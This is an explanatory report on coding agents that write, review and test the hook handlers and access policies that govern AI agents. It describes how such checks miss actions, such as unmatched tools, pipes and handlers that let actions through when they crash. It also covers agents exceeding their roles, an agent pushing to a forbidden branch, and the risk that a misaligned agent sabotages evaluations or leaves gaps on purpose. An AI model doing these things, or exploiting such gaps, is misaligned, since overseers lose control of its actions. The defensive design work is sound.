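# AI coding agents that build their own safety tooling: risks and review practices

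## Coding agents that write the rules agents must obey

A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task in many steps, reading and editing files and running commands and tests. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. An Anthropic analysis of Claude Code alone drew on about 400,000 interactive sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Coding agents usually write ordinary software, but they can also write the programs that limit what AI agents may do, and at least one published tool encourages its users to have agents do this. The same model may therefore write a restriction and later work under it.

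### The model and the software around it

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program, often called a harness, runs it in a loop. The harness sends the model the task, some standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a shell for running commands, a file editor or a connection to a database. The model replies with text, which may include a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool.

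A team that wants to restrict an agent can put the restriction in the text the agent reads or in the harness. Text is easier. Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and a team can write its conventions and prohibitions there. It can also load a "skill", a folder of instructions, when a task seems to call for it. The sentence "never delete customer records without approval" could go in CLAUDE.md or a skill, and it would probably work most of the time. But the model may not follow it, because it is one of many pieces of text that influence what the model writes next. *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, Anthropic's guide for companies that rebuild their software development around agents, classes a skill as an advisory control because nothing forces a session to comply with it.

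The harness can enforce rules more firmly. Claude Code, Cursor and Codex all have hook events, fixed points in the agent's operation at which other programs can run. A program that runs there and allows, blocks or records the action under a rule is called a handler. Agentic Software Engineering's *Hooks*, a page from an online guide to working with coding agents, describes the sequence for the most relevant event here, which Claude Code calls PreToolUse. The event fires after the model requests a command and before the harness runs it. The harness compares the request with a filter that the team has set, such as "shell commands that begin with rm", the command that removes files. If the filter matches, the handler runs regardless of what the model intends. It receives the tool's name, its arguments and the working directory, and returns a decision. If the handler denies the command, the command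 never runs. If the filter does not match, the command runs without the handler checking it.

The two guides disagree about how firmly a hook binds an agent in practice. In the playbook, Anthropic calls hooks deterministic and says they make violations close to impossible, while Agentic Software Engineering warns that hooks are not deterministic and do not really suit mandatory policies. The two claims are mostly about different things. The event fires every time, and a script with a fixed test returns the same verdict on the same request, which is what Anthropic means by deterministic. The warning is about scripts that crash or run out of time, after which the agent continues. Some handlers also pass the request to a language model instead of a script, and then even the verdict can vary. So a handler binds an agent more tightly than a prompt does, but only for the requests its filter catches,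 and only while the handler is working.

### One rule, from wording to release

Suppose a company has an AI customer-service agent that can look up and change entries in its customer database. The company adopts a rule that no agent may delete customer records in the live database without a person's approval. A rule is a statement, in words or in a policy language, of what an agent may or may not do. So far this one exists only in a document, and the company wants to turn it into a safeguard, which is the rule together with the handler, tests and settings that put it into force. The company does this in six steps.

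1. The manager responsible for customer data writes the rule and says what it is for.
2. An author agent turns the rule into a handler that runs before every tool call. Its first version stops any unapproved call to the tool delete_record, though it overlooks merge_records, which also removes records.
3. A reviewer agent, working in a separate session and perhaps on a different model, reads the rule and the code and lists the faults it finds.
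4. A tester agent writes and runs trial cases. A deletion without approval must stop, and a deletion with approval must go through, as must a plain look-up.
5. A named person receives the rule, the code, the review and the test results, and makes the ship decision: put the change into force, return it or reject it.
6. The company releases the handler into the settings of the customer-service agent, preferably in a place where that agent cannot edit it.

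The agents in steps 2 to 4 are development agents, which are coding agents that write, review or test a safeguard. The customer-service agent is a governed agent, which means the finished safeguard checks its actions. One model can fill both roles. A company that buys all its AI from one supplier may well use the same model to write the handler and later to answer customers under it. With a coding tool, both roles can occur in one session, since a Claude Code session can edit a handler that will check the next command in that session.

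The first of two separate risks is shared error. If a model doesn't treat merging records as a kind of deletion when it writes the rules, it may make the same mistake when it works as a customer-service agent, and merge two records where the check is missing. This can happen without any bad intent.

The other worry is that an agent whose goals differ from its developers' could leave a gap on purpose. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) make a closely related argument about the companies that build the most advanced models in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. As those companies delegate more of their research to their own agents, they write, a misaligned agent could sabotage the evaluations of its successor, and the company could then deploy that successor with insufficient safeguards. The argument is about what such an agent could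 do, and it concerns model evaluations more than handlers. The shared-error worry needs much weaker assumptions, and teams have to deal with it even if they have never considered misalignment.

### Wrong verdicts and broken handlers

A handler can give two kinds of wrong verdict. A missed block lets through a forbidden action, such as deleting a customer record without approval. A false block stops a permitted action, such as a deletion that a manager has already approved. Teams tend to notice false blocks much sooner because the person whose task is stopped has a reason to complain, whereas after a missed block the agent appears to be working normally.

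The same rule can let through a dangerous command and block a harmless one. Anthropic's playbook includes a sample handler, a short script meant to control releases to production, the live system that customers use. It blocks any shell command containing both "deploy" and "production" unless someone has set a release authorization. As written, the script would allow a command that starts the same release under another name, such as "./release.sh prod". It would also block a harmless search for the word "deploy" in a file called production.log. The script is a teaching sample and should be judged as one, but checking commands for particular words is a common approach.

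A handler fails open if it lets the action through when it breaks, and fails closed if it blocks the action. The production script fails open in at least one way. It uses a small utility called jq to extract the command from the request. On a machine without jq, the script gets an empty string, finds neither of the two words it looks for, and lets the command through. To fail closed, it would have to block any request it couldn't read.

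For the customer records, failing open means that unapproved deletions go through for as long as the handler is down. Failing closed means that the agent cannot delete anything, approved or not, until someone repairs the handler. Most people would want a handler that protects a live database to fail closed, but might well let one that only tidies up formatting fail open. According to Agentic Software Engineering, the harness fails open by default, so the coding agent carries on after a script error, a network fault or a timeout. Whoever writes a handler therefore has to add code to make it fail closed, and a handler that times out never reaches that code.

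### An open-source project

The clearest public example of agents working on their own restrictions is a small one, Edmonds Commerce's *Claude Code Hooks Daemon* (2026), a free add-on for Claude Code. Without it, developers often have to restart the session before a change to a hook takes effect. The add-on runs the handlers in a separate Python background process (a daemon), and short scripts forward each hook event to it. The daemon restarts in less than a second without interrupting the session, so Claude Code can write a handler, restart the daemon and test the result within the same conversation. Edmonds Commerce advertises this as the main reason to use the add-on.

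At the end of March 2026 the project shipped 72 handlers across 13 event types, along with more than 7,650 tests. Elsewhere the same documentation mentions only five hooks, one per event type, which does not quite match. Some of the handlers are safeguards that block code containing passwords and Git commands that discard work or overwrite shared history. Others keep the agent from silencing the tools that check its code, a shortcut coding agents often take. A few are closer to house style, including one for British spelling.

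The agent also installs the safeguards that govern it. In the recommended procedure, the user pastes an instruction into Claude Code, which then fetches the installation guide, runs the installer and verifies that everything works.

Edmonds Commerce shows that an agent can write, test and install the handlers that govern it, and encourages users to let it do so. It does not state who or what wrote the 72 handlers in the package. The project was also tiny, with two stars on GitHub, so it shows that the practice is feasible but gives little evidence that it is common.

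### A company

The best public document for an ordinary company is Anthropic's playbook, which offers recommendations rather than a case history. Anthropic advises engineering leaders to work with their compliance staff to list the human approvals that must be kept. A platform engineer, who maintains the tools that other engineers use, then writes each approval as a hook. Hooks that nobody may switch off go into centrally managed settings that individual engineers cannot change. Any change to a hook triggers a run of 20 to 50 real tasks to check that the agent still works properly. A person approves the code, and the agent that wrote it has no means of doing so.

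The playbook describes an engineer writing skills, which are advisory texts, with Claude's help, but for hooks it names only the platform engineer. This difference may be unintentional. Agents write most of the other code in the process the playbook describes, so platform engineers probably don't write every hook themselves. This is a guess, since the playbook is not a record of what any company did.

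Published figures for AI-written code at large companies don't separate safeguards from other code, so they don't show how much of the safeguard code AI wrote. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, lists shares of 75% at Google, 60% at Airbnb, and 20% to 30% in some of Microsoft's repositories. The companies report these shares themselves, and some count new code while others count shipped code or any work in which AI assisted.

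### A frontier laboratory

Anthropic reports the highest share. Pistillo and colleagues quote its announcement of its newest models, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), as saying that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of November 2026. This figure counts only code that the company accepted into its shared codebase, so it excludes discarded drafts.

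When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first said that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, he limited the claim to "many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average at the time closer to 50% of merged lines. By the second quarter of 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the code entering production, according to internal data reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The rise looks real, but Anthropic reported the later figure about its own product.

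Claude's share of the code does not by itself show that Claude writes Anthropic's safeguards. The remainder, just under 10%, could in principle contain every handler and monitor the company runs, though that would be surprising, since safeguards are software like the rest.

Two other findings come closer. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents at frontier companies generate the data and test environments for evaluations of other models, and filter and summarise the results. This is safety work, but an evaluation measures a model's behaviour and does not block an action. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Employees could not keep up with the reading and turned to building visibility tools and monitoring chains of agents. The paper describes employees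 as the builders, though they presumably used Claude, since it writes nearly all the company's merged code; this is again an inference.

### Direct and borrowed evidence

There is little direct evidence that agents write safeguards. Documentation from one small project shows that it can be done, and other reports describe agents preparing evaluations, which is related work. None of these sources counts the safeguards that agents have written or measures how often those safeguards fail. Numbers of that kind come mostly from studies of ordinary AI-written software, so anyone estimating the risk has to use those.

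It is reasonable to apply some findings about model-written code to handlers, because handlers are programs. A model that misreads a specification or forgets a case when it writes a billing system will presumably do the same when it writes a handler. Success rates are riskier to apply. A study that scores programs on typical inputs gives most of its credit for the common case. A handler that deals correctly with every call to delete_record would score well even if it missed a merge that removes a customer's record, because the sample would not include that merge.

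## How a written rule becomes a working handler

The customer-records rule is that no agent deletes customer records in the live database without a person's approval. The first handler for it is only a few lines long, but producing it takes several steps. Someone has to decide what the rule means, list the actions it covers, choose a hook event, write the condition, decide what happens on an error, register the handler with the harness and confirm that the harness loads it. A development agent can do almost all of this work, but it can make a mistake at any step and still produce a handler that runs without an error message.

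Vendor documentation and developers' accounts of their own guards provide direct evidence about hooks. The closest evidence on error rates comes from access-control policies, which limit what an application's users may do.

### From a sentence to a list of actions

The first step should turn the manager's sentence into a list of decided cases. The sentence leaves several points open. "Delete" might include merging two records, blanking every field of one, or moving it to an archive. One approval might cover one record or a batch of five hundred. Read literally, "a person" includes the customers who write to the agent, so a customer who asks the company to remove an old account has approved the deletion. The usual failure is that nobody asks about these points. The development agent then settles each one through whatever code it writes, and the code looks just as finished as it would if someone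 had decided them.

Suppose the manager answers that removing a record by any means counts, including a merge, and that only an employee can approve removals, one at a time, in the company's approval system. The next step is to sort all of the governed agent's tools by what they do, using this answer. This requires each tool's code or documentation as well as its name, because the name may not reveal that the tool removes records. For example, merge_records copies the details of one record into another and then removes the first. A model that picks out tools by looking for the word "delete" will miss it and leave a coverage gap, a kind of action that the rule forbids but no handler examines.

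A guard needs a much longer list of actions to check when an agent has a shell than when it has only a handful of tools. Johnson's *Exit Code 2* describes a guard for a project called GovForge, where agents may not push changes directly to "main", the shared branch of the code. The obvious command to block is "git push origin main", but an agent can get the same result by spelling the branch differently, pushing all branches at once, typing a bare "git push" while working on main, or wrapping the command in a second shell. Merging, rebasing and pulling also put new commits on main without the word "commit" appearing in the command. This list takes up nearly all of the guard's 320 lines. The version Johnson describes still had a gap. It examined commands joined by "&&" or ";" separately, but not commands joined by a single "|", so a push after a "|" would get through.

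A company can keep its own list short enough to at least be complete by giving the customer-service agent a few narrow tools and no shell or direct database access.

### The hook event and the condition

After listing the actions, the team picks a hook event and a filter for it. PreToolUse fits this rule because it fires before the tool runs. If a development agent picks PostToolUse, which fires after a tool call, its handler will report each deletion only after the record is gone. In Claude Code, trying to block at that event only sends the error text back to the model, according to the *Hook Stdout Schema Reference*, a third-party table of hook behaviour.

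In Claude Code, the filter can have two parts, a matcher on the tool's name and an optional condition on the command. In one of Anthropic's examples, a script that guards against destructive deletions starts only for shell calls (the matcher) that use the command rm (the condition). Both parts keep the harness from starting scripts it doesn't need, but if either one fails to match a call that the script should check, the script doesn't run.

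Next comes the condition, which turns the sorted list into code that returns a verdict. A short script is enough for this rule. This is the flawed first version:

```
request = parse_json(standard_input)

if request.tool_name == "delete_record":
    if not approved(request.tool_input.record_id):
        print_error("Deleting a record needs an employee's approval.")
        exit 2        # block the call

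exit 0                # no objection
```

The handler correctly blocks an unapproved call to delete_record. But a call to merge_records reaches the last line and goes ahead, and so will a call to any deletion tool the company adds later. The handler also doesn't check which database the agent is using, so it blocks deletions in the test database, which the rule permits. A malformed request crashes the script on its first line, before it can block anything.

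A corrected version denies by default:

```
SAFE_TOOLS    = {find_customer, view_record, add_note}
REMOVAL_TOOLS = {delete_record, merge_records}

function deny(reason):
    print_error(reason)
    exit 2

try:
    request = parse_json(standard_input)
    tool = request.tool_name

    if tool in SAFE_TOOLS: exit 0
    if database_in_use() == TEST_DATABASE: exit 0

    if tool in REMOVAL_TOOLS:
        records = records_removed_by(request)
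        if records is not empty
           and each of them has an unused approval: exit 0
        deny("Removing a record needs an employee's approval.")

    deny("Nobody has classified the tool " + tool)
on any error:
    deny("The check failed, so the call may not run.")
```

On the live database, this handler allows a call only if its code explicitly permits it. It recognises merge_records because someone added that tool to its list. Without that entry, it would still block merges, because it blocks every unlisted tool. It checks for approvals in the approval system, which the governed agent must not be able to edit. An "approved" field in the request would be worthless, because the model writes the request.

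Denying by default blocks more than the rule does. If the company adds a harmless tool for sending receipts, the handler will block it until someone classifies it, though people will soon report this false block. The list of safe tools is now the weak spot. If add_note is on it and turns out to be able to overwrite a whole record, the handler will allow the overwrite. The matcher also has to change, because if it still names only delete_record, the harness will never start the handler for a merge.

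### How a handler blocks a call, and what happens when it breaks

Every program returns a number, called an exit code, when it ends. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure, but in Claude Code a handler can block a call by ending with exit code 2. It can also block a call by printing a "deny" decision in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, as Anthropic's sample script does. Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained* lists the outcomes by exit code, and the *Hook Stdout Schema Reference* describes what happens when the operating system stops a handler.

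| How the handler ends | What happens to the pending tool call |
|---|---|
| Exit code 0, nothing printed | It goes ahead |
| Exit code 0, "deny" decision printed | Claude Code blocks it and shows the model the reason |
| Exit code 2 | Claude Code blocks it and sends the model the error text |
| Exit code 1 or any other code | It goes ahead, with an error notice in the transcript |
| Stopped by a signal from outside | It goes ahead |

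A handler that enforces a policy has to end with exit code 2. The Prompt Shelf reproduces the official warning that Claude Code carries on after exit code 1, which many scripts return when they crash and which a programmer might also choose to refuse an action. Another mistake is to have the script catch its own error, print nothing and end with 0, which signals no objection.

Codex works in much the same way. *Codex CLI Hooks*, an independent guide (Vaughan, 2026), gives the same two signals, a printed "deny" or exit code 2. An earlier guide by Vaughan with the same name lists failing open among the design principles of Codex hooks. If a handler crashes, times out or returns invalid JSON, Codex marks it as failed and carries out the action. According to OpenAI, Codex also starts all matching command hooks at the same time, so a handler cannot rely on another one having finished first. If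 one script records approvals and another reads them, the second may check before an approval has been recorded.

The catch-all at the end of the corrected handler therefore covers only errors that occur while the script is running. It does not cover a timeout or a machine that lacks the language the script needs. Claude Code has had a setting for such failures, called onFailure, since version 2.1.295. If a team sets it to "block", the harness stops the action when the handler fails. A handler that guards a live database ought to have this setting, but a development agent that works from older documentation may well leave it out.

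### Registration and loading

A correct handler does nothing until an entry in the settings names it. This step takes the handler file and its filter as input and produces that entry. The entry is easy to forget, and nothing looks wrong to anyone who browses the files without it.

Johnson's guard exists because of such an oversight. On 11 April 2026 an automated agent pushed a change directly to GovForge's main branch, although three documents prohibited this. The project's hook file was an empty stub from a sibling project and had no entry in the settings. The operator had also switched off the confirmation prompt that might have caught the push. Johnson replaced the stub with a working guard 49 minutes after the push, and afterwards added tests that fail if the file is empty or the entry is missing. In early May, three of the six active projects that Johnson reviewed still had hook stubs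 with no entry in the settings.

According to OpenAI, Codex also requires someone to review and trust a hook before it runs, unless the hook comes from an organisation's managed settings. This is a sensible precaution against hostile hooks, but it means that a handler a development agent has just written and registered may be inactive even though it looks active in the settings file.

The most reliable way to confirm that a handler has loaded is to have the governed agent try to delete a dummy record without approval and see whether the handler blocks the call. Sending the same request directly to the script is a weaker test because it bypasses the filter and the settings.

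### A guardrail that missed a file edit

In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (2026), Markus Eisele describes a gap much like the one for merge_records. He asked a coding agent to change one endpoint of a small web application and adjust its test without touching the configuration file. He also wrote a hook for the agent, IBM's command-line tool Bob Shell, to allow edits only in two source folders. The agent made the change and the test passed, but he found in the tool calls that neither edit had gone through his hook. The hook's matcher named the write_file tool, and the agent had used apply_diff, which applies a patch to a file.

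After he widened the matcher to four editing tools, the hook caught apply_diff but also blocked an edit to a permitted file. The handler had looked for the tool's arguments in a field called "input", as documented, and returned exit code 2 when it could not find that field. Once he changed the handler to accept several field names, the edit went through. A link inside a permitted folder can also point to the forbidden configuration file, so the handler has to resolve each path to its real location before checking it.

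This was one developer's experiment on a toy application, and it caused no harm. He saw the false block at once because his handler failed closed on input it couldn't read. If it had failed open, the edits would have gone through and the hook would have seemed to work. He found the missed block only by reading the log of a session that had apparently gone well. The widened matcher still didn't cover shell commands, which can also edit files.

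### Policies that compile and policies that mean what was asked

Cases like these show how a handler goes wrong but not how often. Researchers have counted similar errors in access-control policies. A policy in a language such as Cedar or Rego states who may do what to which resource, and a program called a policy engine uses it to allow or deny each request, much as a handler does. The studies mostly cover policies for users of ordinary applications, and none tested a handler inside an agent's harness.

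The best models can now write policies that almost always compile. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro write policies for 228 public GitHub projects in Cedar, Rego or a third language, OpenFGA. The models saw each project's code, comments and documentation, but not its existing policy. When the language's official checker rejected a policy, the model received the error messages and tried again. After these repairs, 99% to 100% of the policies passed. By comparison, 41% to 56% of the developers' own policies failed, depending on the language. Some of those failures were trivial, though. In one popular monitoring project, all the policy files became valid once the researchers added a missing configuration file.

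A policy that passes the checker can still give wrong answers. Measuring this requires a test oracle, a source of correct answers to compare results against, and the projects had no reliable one. Mostofa and colleagues therefore gave the same code and documentation to two other models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2, which wrote test requests, each with its expected answer and the lines of evidence supporting it. The policies gave the expected answer in 98.2% to 99.6% of cases for OpenFGA, 82.0% to 86.5% for Cedar and 76.3% to 80.2% for Rego.

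The difference probably comes from how many conditions an answer depends on. About four in five OpenFGA cases depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego cases depended on six or more. The customer-records rule depends on the tool, the database, the record and the state of the approval, so the Cedar and Rego figures are likely the better guide to it.

Two people checked a random 390 of the tests and judged 91.5% to 96.9% of them correct, depending on the language, so some of the disagreement is the fault of the tests. There are also reasons to think that the agreement figures flatter the policies:

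- The models that wrote the policies and the models that wrote the tests read the same evidence. They may therefore make correlated errors, mistakes that tend to fall on the same cases.
- The pipeline rechecked tests that disagreed with the policy, but a test that wrongly agreed got no such second look.
- For OpenFGA and Rego, the test-writing models built their requests from the names in the generated policy, so they could not test anything the policy had left out. If a policy had no notion of merging, no test would have tried a merge.
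- Even with both models' tests combined, between 17% and 29% of the rules, relations or lines in the policies went unexercised.

In one photo-sharing application, the developers' policy let only the user JoePublic view an album called DoePublicPhotos. The generated policies opened the album to every signed-in user and passed every test from both models. Mostofa and colleagues count this as a useful generalisation, and given the album's name they may be right. In a safeguard, however, a person should decide whether to extend access from one user to all signed-in users, and the tests would not have alerted anyone to that change.

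Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, started from short written requirements, which are closer to the manager's one sentence. They had Claude translate 372 statements from an existing collection into Rego in two ways, first with a single prompt and then with a pipeline. The pipeline split each statement into its parts (allow or deny, who, which action, which resource, under what condition, for what purpose), checked the parts against a list of valid terms, generated the code and returned any compiler errors to the model. A policy counted as correct if it compiled, passed a style checker, allowed a request it should allow and refused one it should refuse. The pipeline produced a correct policy for 50.3% of the statements, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt.

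Most of that gap comes from missing output. The single prompt yielded any Rego at all for only 77 statements, and on those 77 the scores were much closer, 90.9% against 74.0%. For safeguards, the more useful result is a list of four faults that compile without a warning:

- The model leaves out an active deny rule, so nothing overrides another rule that permits the action.
- It drops a qualifier such as "for their team". In the customer example, "may delete with approval" would become "may delete".
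- It turns one person into a whole role, so that "the assigned nurse" becomes any nurse.
- It omits the default answer. A request that matches no rule then gets neither yes nor no, and the surrounding program may treat that as yes.

The single prompt produced a proper deny rule in 3 of the 8 cases that needed one, and the pipeline did so in 7. For conditions about ownership, the single prompt succeeded in 2 of 5 cases and the pipeline in all 5. These samples are too small for the rates to mean much, but the faults are easy to recognise.

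The tests in this study are weak evidence that a policy preserves the meaning of the written rule, because they come from the same breakdown of the rule as the policy. The pipeline then adjusts them to fit the conditions it finds in the generated code. If the breakdown omits the words "with approval", both the policy and its tests will omit them. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that their measure does not establish equivalence with the original intent, and they want to generate the tests independently in future.

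A stricter method is to compare two policies over every possible request. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, had several models explain 587 policies for Amazon's cloud in English and then, in a fresh session, rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. A rebuilt policy was correct only if it allowed exactly the same requests as the original. Most of the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, rebuilt 86% to 94% of the policies correctly, compared with 15% to 46% for models without reasoning. One reasoning model, a version of Claude, apparently reached only 36%, even though its explanations were consistent. When the reasoning models were shown a policy and had to predict whether it would allow each of 20 sample requests, they were right only 59% to 68% of the time, and guessing would get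 about half.

Grok 3 scored best in that experiment, so the models tested are old and current ones probably do better, but the errors are still worth knowing. For example, given a rule that developers may read project files, a model might grant access to everything whose name begins with "project-" when the rule's author meant only the folder "project-data". Vatsa, Hall and Eiers present such subtly over-broad policies as illustrations and did not count how often they occur.

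### What a verifier can prove

Testing tries a limited number of requests. A formal verifier translates a policy into a logical formula, and a solver then determines whether any request at all could violate a stated property. Let $A(P)$ be the set of requests that a policy $P$ allows. A team can state a ceiling $C$, which limits what the policy may allow among a certain kind of request $S$, and a floor $F$, which the policy must allow:

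$A(P) \cap S \subseteq A(C)$ and $A(F) \subseteq A(P)$

For the customer records, $S$ could be all removals from the live database. The ceiling would contain only approved removals. The floor would contain the same removals, so that a policy cannot pass by blocking everything. If the policy breaks the ceiling, the solver returns a counterexample, such as an unapproved removal that the policy allows. If the solver finds none, then no request that the policy's vocabulary can express breaks the ceiling, which no number of ordinary tests could establish.

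*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses these checks for Cedar policies. A model breaks the written requirements into small statements, a reviewer approves each one, and the system calculates the floors and ceilings from them. The model then writes the policy and, after each failed check, is told to tighten or loosen it. On 221 benchmark tasks that came with ready-made targets, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both eventually produced a passing policy every time. The approach applies directly to agents. Amazon's AgentCore service translates plain-language rules into Cedar and formally checks them for general faults such as contradictions, but it has no reviewed target for each requirement.

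A policy could pass every formal check and still be wrong. The researchers tested 200 further cases, each with a reference policy that a conventional program had compiled from an exact specification. A policy counted as correct only if it allowed exactly the same requests as the reference. With GPT-6-Luna, AutoCedar produced a correct policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 for a plain request to the same model. Three AutoCedar runs did not finish. The other 19 policies passed every check but were incorrect because of errors in their floors or ceilings. In 17 of the 19, the floor included requests that the reference policy denied, so a policy could pass only by allowing too much.

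A second comparison used 316 requests based on requirements documents from healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar decided 268 correctly, compared with 109 for the plain request. Most of AutoCedar's failures were requests that its vocabulary could not express. Real requirements may be harder than the 200 reference cases because they tend to leave out more detail, whereas a model wrote the reference cases from exact specifications. A person can act as AutoCedar's reviewer, but the published experiments don't measure how well that works.

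A verifier checks a policy against a formal statement of the requirement, but it has nothing to check that statement against. AutoCedar, for example, creates checks only for actions that the requirements allow or restrict. If the company's document covers deleting records but never mentions merging them, no check limits when merge_records is allowed. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, so merges might happen to stay blocked. But if the model adds a general permission to edit records that also covers merging, every check will still pass.

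The vocabulary can hide an error in the same way. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a music-sharing app that lets band members download an album. If the system records only that a user is "a band member", and not which band they belong to, members of any band can download it, and no later check can detect the mistake.

A proof about a policy also does not cover the program around it. It assumes that the harness sends every relevant call to the policy engine and that the approval in the request is genuine. If a hook's matcher names only delete_record, merges will bypass the policy, whether or not it has been proven.

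Vatsa, Hall and Eiers see a paradox here. An existing tool can compile a complete, unambiguous specification without a language model, but if the specification is ambiguous, there is nothing to check the model's reading against. The paradox is slightly overstated, because a model can help people complete a specification. AutoCedar, for example, prompts its reviewer to check whether a list of permitted cases is exhaustive. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers instead start from the finished policy. Their tool, PolicySummarizer, calculates which requests the policy allows and summarizes them as a short, readable pattern. It can also describe how two versions of a policy differ. In their user study, the tool raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change. With a similar summary of the first customer-records handler, the manager could find merge_records among the calls that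 go ahead without approval, provided that the manager knows what a merge does.

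## Dividing the work between author, reviewer and tester agents

Accountants have long divided the work of making payments among several people, a practice they call separation of duties. One clerk enters new suppliers in the books, another approves their invoices, and a third compares the bank statement with the ledger. A clerk who did all of this alone could invent a supplier, pay it and hide the payment. When the work is divided, that fraud takes at least two people, and the other clerks can catch an honest mistake.

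Computer security adopted separation of duties and enforces it with permissions. A strict version forbids anyone from holding two conflicting roles. A looser version lets one person hold both roles but not use both on the same transaction, so a manager may approve her colleagues' expenses but not her own. The looser version suits development agents better because a company may well want the same model to write one handler and review another.

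Role separation applies to safeguards the practice of dividing duties between clerks to prevent fraud. Different agents or people write, review, test and approve a change, and permissions enforce the division. Some of the benefit is lost when the roles go to sessions of the same model. Two clerks have different interests, and either can lose their job over a fraud, whereas two sessions of the same model probably make many of the same mistakes and don't face that penalty. Permissions still work because an agent without write access to a file can't change it, whichever model it runs on.

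Nearly all the evidence on dividing work between agents comes from ordinary software or administrative tasks, and very little from safeguards.

### Who may read, write and approve what

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts IEEE 1012, a standard for critical software under which verifiers should be independent of the developers in technique, management and funding. For agents, technical independence means that the verifier does not see the builder's conversation or reasoning, and perhaps runs on a different model. Managerial independence means that the builder's own control loop cannot start, configure or stop the verifier. The paper replaces funding with incentives, meaning that nobody should reward the verifier for letting the builder's work pass.

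They add two rules about what passes between the agents. The verifier demonstrates faults but never repairs them, because a verifier that repairs code becomes a second builder. The builder receives the input that caused a failure but not the test itself, so it cannot tailor its code to the tests.

The table below applies these ideas to the customer-records handler. It splits the verifier into a reviewer and a tester, and adds a coordinator to hand out the tasks.

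| Role | May read | May write | May approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule author (the manager for customer data) | Everything | The rule and the list of decided cases | The meaning of the rule |
| Handler author (agent) | The rule, the tools' documentation, reported faults | The handler and its settings entry, on a separate branch | Nothing |
| Reviewer (agent) | The rule, the tools' documentation and the handler, but not the author's conversation | Comments | Nothing |
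| Tester (agent) | The rule and the tools' documentation; the handler only after fixing a first set of tests | Tests and test results | Nothing |
| Coordinator (script or agent) | The status of each step | Task assignments | Nothing |
| Person who makes the ship decision | Everything | The decision and the reasons for it | The release |

Limiting what the tester can read matters as much as limiting what it can write. A tester that started by reading the first handler would see delete_record and write tests for it. A tester that starts from the rule and the documentation of every tool is more likely to notice merge_records and ask whether the rule covers merges. In Sion and April's experiment with three small software services, a verifier that began with only the specification raised at least one open question about it in 91% of runs.

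Someone has to answer those questions, so the rule author still has work to do after writing "no agent deletes customer records". *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a system that records each agent rule's origin, the engineer who owns it and a link to the change that introduced it. The customer-records rule would name the manager as its owner, so an agent unsure about merges could send her the question instead of settling it in code.

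### Role names without permissions

Suppose the company opens three sessions in the same project folder, names them author, reviewer and tester, and tells the reviewer not to change any code. All three sessions share a login and a shell, and can write to every file. If the reviewer notices that merges are missing, it can add them to the handler itself, and nobody will have reviewed the addition. If a test fails, the author can edit the test. The roles are set only by instructions in a prompt, which the model may not follow.

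In *The Role Specialization Model (RSM)*, Fernández-y-Fernández and Aguilar Cisneros (2026) describe a case in which one tool took over part of another's role. One developer used three AI tools to build a small desktop program that charts climate data. Antigravity, an agent-based code editor, was to generate the program as its "architect". Gemini CLI, a command-line tool, was to analyse the design and write the documentation. Qwen Code, a model on the developer's own computer, was to restructure and test the code. But after analysing the design, Gemini CLI went on to restructure the code without being told to. This left Qwen Code with only a module for checking dates and a suite of ten tests.

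The two researchers blame the lack of an explicit boundary between the tasks, the tools' overlapping capabilities, and the trouble of explaining the whole project again to another tool. The analyst also had write access. With read-only access, it presumably could not have gone beyond making a proposal.

The case study does not show whether three roles produced a better program than one tool would have, because it covers one project with no comparison and the researcher who built the program also rated its quality. Two of the three tools ran on Gemini models, so the roles were less diverse than they appear. The code passed all its unit tests, but the developer had to correct the agents several times.

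Greg Arnold of the US company Sawyer Technical Materials ran into the same problem in a larger project, where he used ten agent personas to build a commercial online platform with 62 database tables, billing, logins and separate data for each customer. He used the term "builder-auditor conflation" for cases where one agent builds something and then reviews its own work. He identified eight failures that he considers absent from traditional software development. Some concern the product, such as database queries that fail to keep customers' data separate. Others concern the division of work, such as giving tasks that require judgment to models chosen for their coding.

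He also found a systematic self-assessment bias when agents classified their own changes for review. An agent that decides how closely others look at its work can end up with a light review even if no one intends it. For example, an author agent that adds a tool to the handler's safe list might honestly label the change "minor configuration".

Arnold's remedies don't depend on the agent's cooperation. A script checks what a change touches and assigns the level of review, whatever the agent has reported. For the customer-records handler, such a script could send every change in the safeguards folder to full review. Each phase starts with a fresh context, so one role's muddled conversation history doesn't carry over to the next. An auditor must grade the work and publish the scorecard before fixing anything.

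This last rule is weaker than Sion and April's, under which the verifier never fixes anything. It preserves a record of the original faults, but an auditor that then repairs the handler has written code that needs another reviewer. Arnold describes a design and the reasons for it based on building one platform, which is decent evidence that these failures occur but weak evidence that the remedies prevent them.

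### How a repository refuses self-approval

On GitHub, the account that opens a pull request cannot approve it. The repository's owner can protect the main branch so that every change needs approval from another account, and can also require that approval to come from a named owner of the affected files.

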